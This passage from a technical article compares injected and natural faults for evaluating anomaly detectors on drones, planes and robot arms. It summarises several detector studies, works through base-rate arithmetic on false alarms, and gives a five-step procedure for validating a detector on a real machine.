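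The processed dataset has 47 flights, 37 with a fault and 10 without. The engine fails in 23 flights, and the recording continues for only 16 seconds on average after the failure. All the faults are sudden, and none affects a sensor. Keipour and colleagues left out many faults that could have destroyed the plane, such as an elevator stuck all the way down, so the data can't show whether a detector would catch those.

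*TGTV* (2026) trains and tests a detector on 46 of these flights, leaving out one that it counts as unlabelled. The 46 flights provide 46,885 time points, but only ten flights are fault-free throughout. A detector that raises no false alarms on those ten could still raise them on as many as 26% of fault-free flights in general.

Natural faults are harder to collect than injected ones. In *UAV-SEAD*, Kabaoglu and Sariel (2026) gathered over 52 hours of data from 1,396 flights of small four-rotor drones, without causing any faults. Human experts looked for moments when a drone's estimate of its own position or orientation was wrong. They found nothing wrong in 900 flights. In 141 of the other 496, they noticed abnormal behaviour but couldn't assign it to any of their four classes. Kabaoglu and Sariel write that the other datasets in their comparison contain faults that researchers injected,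 for example by cutting propellers.

Neither dataset involves a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but a researcher could still use the natural faults for the missing comparison of rankings. OOD-RL-Bench accepts logged runs that have the standard fields, and a placeholder could fill in for the reward. The researcher would fit the detectors on some of the normal flights and rank them on the flights with natural faults, then inject sensor faults into other normal flights and rank the detectors again. Both rankings would come from the same kind of machine, so only the origin of the faults would differ.

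### How natural faults differ from injected ones

**One cause can affect many readings.** OOD-RL-Bench draws separate noise for each reading, and most suites also draw new noise at each step. Kabaoglu and Sariel explain that vibration on a drone disturbs the gyroscopes and accelerometers together. The software sums their readings over time to estimate speed and position, so the errors accumulate and a fast vibration can become a slow drift in the estimates. An off-centre load also changes the accelerations, motor commands and current at the same time. A detector that rates the readings jointly may therefore do better on real faults than its benchmark score suggests, while one that rates each reading separately may do worse.

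**Several faults can occur in one run.** The suites inject one fault per episode. In the plane dataset, only one flight combines two kinds of fault, a stuck rudder and stuck ailerons. In the natural data, such mixtures seem uncommon but do occur. The experts' class labels add up to 1,404 for 1,396 flights, so at most eight flights belong to more than one class. A flight can also contain several anomalies of the same class, and some of the 141 unclassified flights may be mixtures that nobody could separate.

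**Real wear is much slower than simulated drift.** Mittag and colleagues describe their gradual drift as a model of lost lubricant or stiffening joints. The drift reaches full strength in 200 steps, which is four seconds of simulated time in LunarLander. A real joint may take months to stiffen, so no single episode contains the change from normal to worn. A detector that looks for changes within an episode would miss it. A detector that compares the machine with clean data recorded earlier could notice it, but might also respond to every harmless sign of age.

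**Nobody knows exactly when a natural fault began.** Even in the plane dataset, where the researchers switched the faults on themselves, the first fault label can come up to 0.2 seconds late. Kabaoglu and Sariel's labels are meant to mark regions of interest, not exact start and end times. If an expert marks a drift three seconds late, a detector that responds immediately appears to raise three seconds of false alarms. In simulation, many detectors differ by delays of a few steps, which are too small to measure with such labels.

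Real faults are usually rare, but faulty flights make up 79% of the plane dataset and 36% of the natural one. The second figure is high partly because the drones were still being developed during some of the flights. Neither percentage estimates how often a finished product would fail.

**Clean flight data varies from day to day.** In a simulator, two clean episodes usually differ only in their random seed. Real drones encounter weather that shifts the barometer reading, poor light that disrupts camera-based positioning, and shiny floors that cause errors in distance sensors. Some of this variation is harmful, but much of it isn't, and a detector fitted on one day's flights may flag harmless differences in the next day's.

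The last difference probably matters most for false alarms. Addressing it requires more varied clean data, and adding more kinds of injected fault does not help.

### Tests on physical robots

Willibald, Sliwowski and Lee (2025) combined two detectors in *Multimodal Anomaly Detection with a Mixture-of-Experts*. One compares the arm's position and contact forces with those in successful runs. The other compares a camera image with the stage that the task should have reached. At each moment, the system uses the output of the more confident detector to determine whether to raise an alarm.

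In the first task, a robot had to grasp a box and lock it into a gripper. The test set had 47 successful and 35 unsuccessful executions of individual steps of the task. The combined detector raised its alarm after 0.47 seconds on average, compared with 1.20 seconds for the force detector and 1.23 for the camera detector. It was faster because each detector covered a different kind of failure: the camera detector raised its alarm first when the gripper missed the box, and the force detector did when the gripper's slides jammed. The combined detector's accuracy per frame was about equal to the force detector's.

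In the second task, a robot poured orange juice into a glass. The combined detector's F1 score, which balances missed anomalies against false alarms, was 87%, compared with 83% and 70% for its two parts. Its average delay was −0.3 seconds, so on average the alarm came before the labelled start of the anomaly. Some early alarms were real warnings, such as when the bottle tilted outside the safe region before any juice spilled. But Willibald and colleagues measure the delay to the first alarm, so an accidental early alarm also lowers the average delay. In one run, the detector raised a false alarm well before juice dripped down the bottle. All 27 test runs in this task were failures, so the test doesn't show how often the detector would interrupt a successful pour.

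People pushed the robot on purpose in both tasks, but Willibald and colleagues don't say whether the missed boxes, jammed slides and empty bottles were also deliberate. The robots learned their movements from human demonstrations, without reinforcement learning.

Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to the simulated benchmarks in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*. They used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train a policy to reach for a door handle, then ran it on a real arm. Without any staged disturbance, the policy succeeded in 16 of 25 runs (64%). Their detector converts each wrist-camera image into a list of features and measures its distance to the nearest of 3,700 clean images.

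The test set had 467 frames, 96 of them anomalous. The detector found 82.3% of the anomalous frames, and 73.8% of the frames it flagged were anomalous. This means it correctly flagged 79 frames and wrongly flagged 28, or 7.5% of the 371 clean frames. At the detector's speed of 15 frames per second, that is about one false alarm per second of normal operation, although the false alarms probably came in bursts. Santhanam and colleagues noticed that many of them came from images blurred by the robot's own motion.

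Santhanam and colleagues staged most of the anomalies by holding a hand or an object in front of the handle, or by starting the arm where it couldn't see the handle. Noise in the observations caused some other wrong paths. They chose the alarm threshold on 692 frames that included the same kinds of anomaly, so the test doesn't show how well the threshold would work on an unexpected kind. One failure the detector missed was a collision with the handle. The wrist camera may have shown little that was unusual, and they suggest adding force or sound measurements.

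The detector was useful despite its errors. When it raised an alarm, the robot paused, moved slightly, and then restarted from a better position if the anomaly persisted. With staged disturbances, the policy alone failed in all 20 trials, while the policy with detection and recovery succeeded in 75%. In a second test, with a ready-made policy that put a toy apple in a bowl, the success rate rose from 48% to 60%, a difference of three successes in 25 runs that could easily be due to chance.

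### Detecting an injection and detecting a failure

A benchmark counts an injected change as an anomaly whether or not it does damage. In *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter. Their system checks each short sequence of commands a robot policy proposes and corrects any that look unlike an expert's. To test the check, they altered the commands of a nearly perfect policy in three simulated tasks. They set the threshold so that the check flagged only 0.3% of unaltered sequences.

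| Change to the commands | Share of altered sequences detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise added | 100% | 1.00 |
| Movement slowed | 93% | 0.99 |
| Constant offset in one dimension | 76% | 0.98 |
| Previous sequence repeated | 34% | 0.78 |

Repeated sequences accounted for about 69% of all the misses. Sun and colleagues point out that a repeated sequence can still suit the situation. If an arm needs to keep moving left, repeating "move left" does no harm. The label is still 1 because the experimenters made a change, but no operator would want an alarm in that case.

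We therefore can't tell from the 34% how many failures the check would miss. If 20 of 100 repeated sequences would make the robot fail, a check that detects 34 of the 100 scores 34% whether it catches 19 of the 20 dangerous ones (95%) or only 5 (25%).

Sun and colleagues didn't label the harmful sequences, but they ran each corrector twice, once on every sequence and once only on those that the check flagged. On a keypad task, the policy succeeded 72.4% of the time in both runs with their main corrector. The results also differed little on the other two tasks, which suggests that many of the changes the check missed were unimportant. This evidence is indirect because correcting every sequence can also spoil good commands, and the averages cover all four changes, not just repetition. Under repetition alone, the policy succeeded only 47% of the time, so some of the repeated sequences must have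 been harmful.

They also tested a correction method on a real arm with a policy that made its own mistakes, so nobody had to stage errors. Success at plugging in a charger rose from 18 of 40 attempts to all 40. The experiment measured only whether the robot completed the task. It couldn't measure detection because it had no labels for individual commands, and the corrector apparently ran on every sequence without the detection check.

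A benchmark can narrow this gap by reporting detection separately for harmless and harmful changes, as with changed physics.

### Lessons from image classification

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) directly compared artificial and natural changes in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, testing 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. The artificial changes included noise, blur and simulated fog. One of the natural changes was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that some of the same researchers had helped collect earlier to reproduce a standard test set.

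More accurate classifiers usually do better on any test, so Taori and colleagues first adjusted for accuracy. Suppose classifiers that score 80% on the original photographs typically score 68% on the new ones. A classifier that scores 80% on the originals and 70% on the new ones is two percentage points more robust than expected. They measured this surplus on the artificial changes and on ImageNetV2. Among classifiers trained with special methods or extra data, the two surpluses had a correlation of only 0.24. For small edits designed to fool a classifier, the correlation was −0.05.

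Taori and colleagues found that brightness changes and Gaussian blur predicted robustness to some natural shifts better than other corruptions did, although none was a consistent predictor. Classifiers trained to resist deliberate edits also coped better than expected with small changes between neighbouring video frames. A follow-up, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), reports that some selections of corruptions predict natural robustness much better than existing benchmarks do. These findings support choosing injected faults that resemble the expected real ones, and distrusting averages over faults that weren't chosen this way.

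The comparison with novelty detection is limited, partly because Taori and colleagues measured whether classifiers kept giving correct answers, while a novelty detector only has to notice that something changed. ImageNetV2 also contains slightly different photographs rather than faults. A simulated dead camera pixel or frozen sensor resembles the real fault much more closely than a noisy old photograph resembles a new one. Benchmark results for simple sensor faults may therefore carry over to real faults better than the classifier results carried over to new photographs. The image results give more reason for caution about wear, weather and unfamiliar surroundings.

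### What injected faults are good for

With injected faults, unlike natural ones, the tester knows the exact step at which the fault began, can repeat it with another detector or policy, and can crash a simulated lander thousands of times without hurting anyone. Kabaoglu and Sariel note that it may take hundreds of flights to encounter a single natural anomaly. A comparison of ten policies and 15 detectors, like the one in November, would be very expensive on real aircraft.

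These benchmarks can also rule out a detector. A detector that scores 0.5 on a faithful simulation of a delayed sensor probably won't find the same delay on a real machine, where there is more variation. A good score is weaker evidence because the detector may have relied on something that exists only in the simulator, such as perfectly repeatable clean runs.

A poor score rules out a detector only if the simulation is faithful. An edited recording does not faithfully simulate a sensor delay if the agent itself reads the delayed sensor. The November study's main average also can't show whether a detector will work on delays or changed physics, because it excludes both.

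### When real faults are rare

Even a detector whose test results carry over exactly can raise mostly false alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs in one episode out of 1,000, and the detector catches 95% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of clean episodes. In 100,000 episodes, it catches 95 of the 100 faults and raises false alarms in 999 of the 99,900 clean episodes. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

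The detection rate is 95% in every row of this table:

| Episodes with a fault | False alarms per clean episode | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in a balanced test | 1% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 90% |

Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely help, because real alarms would still make up about 9% of all alarms. Reducing false alarms helps far more, but a low false alarm rate is difficult to verify. A tester needs about 3,000 clean episodes without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

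Whether 9% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If the robot pauses for five seconds, as in the door-handle test, ten unnecessary pauses for each real fault may be acceptable. If each alarm stops a production line and calls out an engineer, people will probably start ignoring the detector or turn it off.

### Carrying a result over to a machine

An engineer who has found a promising detector in a benchmark can check it on the actual machine in five steps:

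1. **List the faults to expect.** Repair records, manufacturers' warnings and the people who run the machine are better guides than a benchmark's list. For each fault, the engineer should write down which readings it would affect, how quickly it would develop and how large it must be to cause harm. If the benchmark contains nothing similar, its score says little about that fault.

2. **Record normal variation in the field.** The clean data should cover different days, loads, operators, lighting and battery levels. Twenty episodes from each of 15 days are more informative than 300 from one afternoon. They should all use the policy that will run after deployment.

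3. **Refit the detector and set a new threshold.** A threshold from the simulator is unlikely to suit real sensors. The engineer should keep whole days out of the fitting data and use some of them to set the threshold and others to check it. Episodes from the same day can share the same light or temperature, so splitting them between fitting and checking makes the false alarm rate look too low.

4. **Stage the faults that are safe.** The engineer can begin by altering only the detector's copy of a sensor reading, which leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. Faults that the agent itself experiences can follow at low speed, such as a covered camera or a known extra weight, with someone ready to take over as in the plane tests. It helps to inject the same faults in the simulator. If an extra weight gives an AUROC of 0.9 there and 0.6 on the machine, the simulated results for other physics faults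 are probably too optimistic as well.

5. **Run the detector silently.** The detector records its alarms, but neither the machine nor its operators act on them. The existing safety systems stay in charge. Someone then reviews every alarm, along with a random sample of episodes without one, because a review of alarms alone can't reveal missed faults.

A silent run measures false alarms much better than detection. With one fault per 1,000 episodes, 3,000 episodes contain three faults on average, with a 5% chance of none. Even if the detector catches three out of three, its true detection rate could be as low as 37%. The staged faults remain the main evidence that the detector can detect anything. The engineer should repeat them, along with the clean recordings, whenever the policy, the sensors or the machine's job changes.
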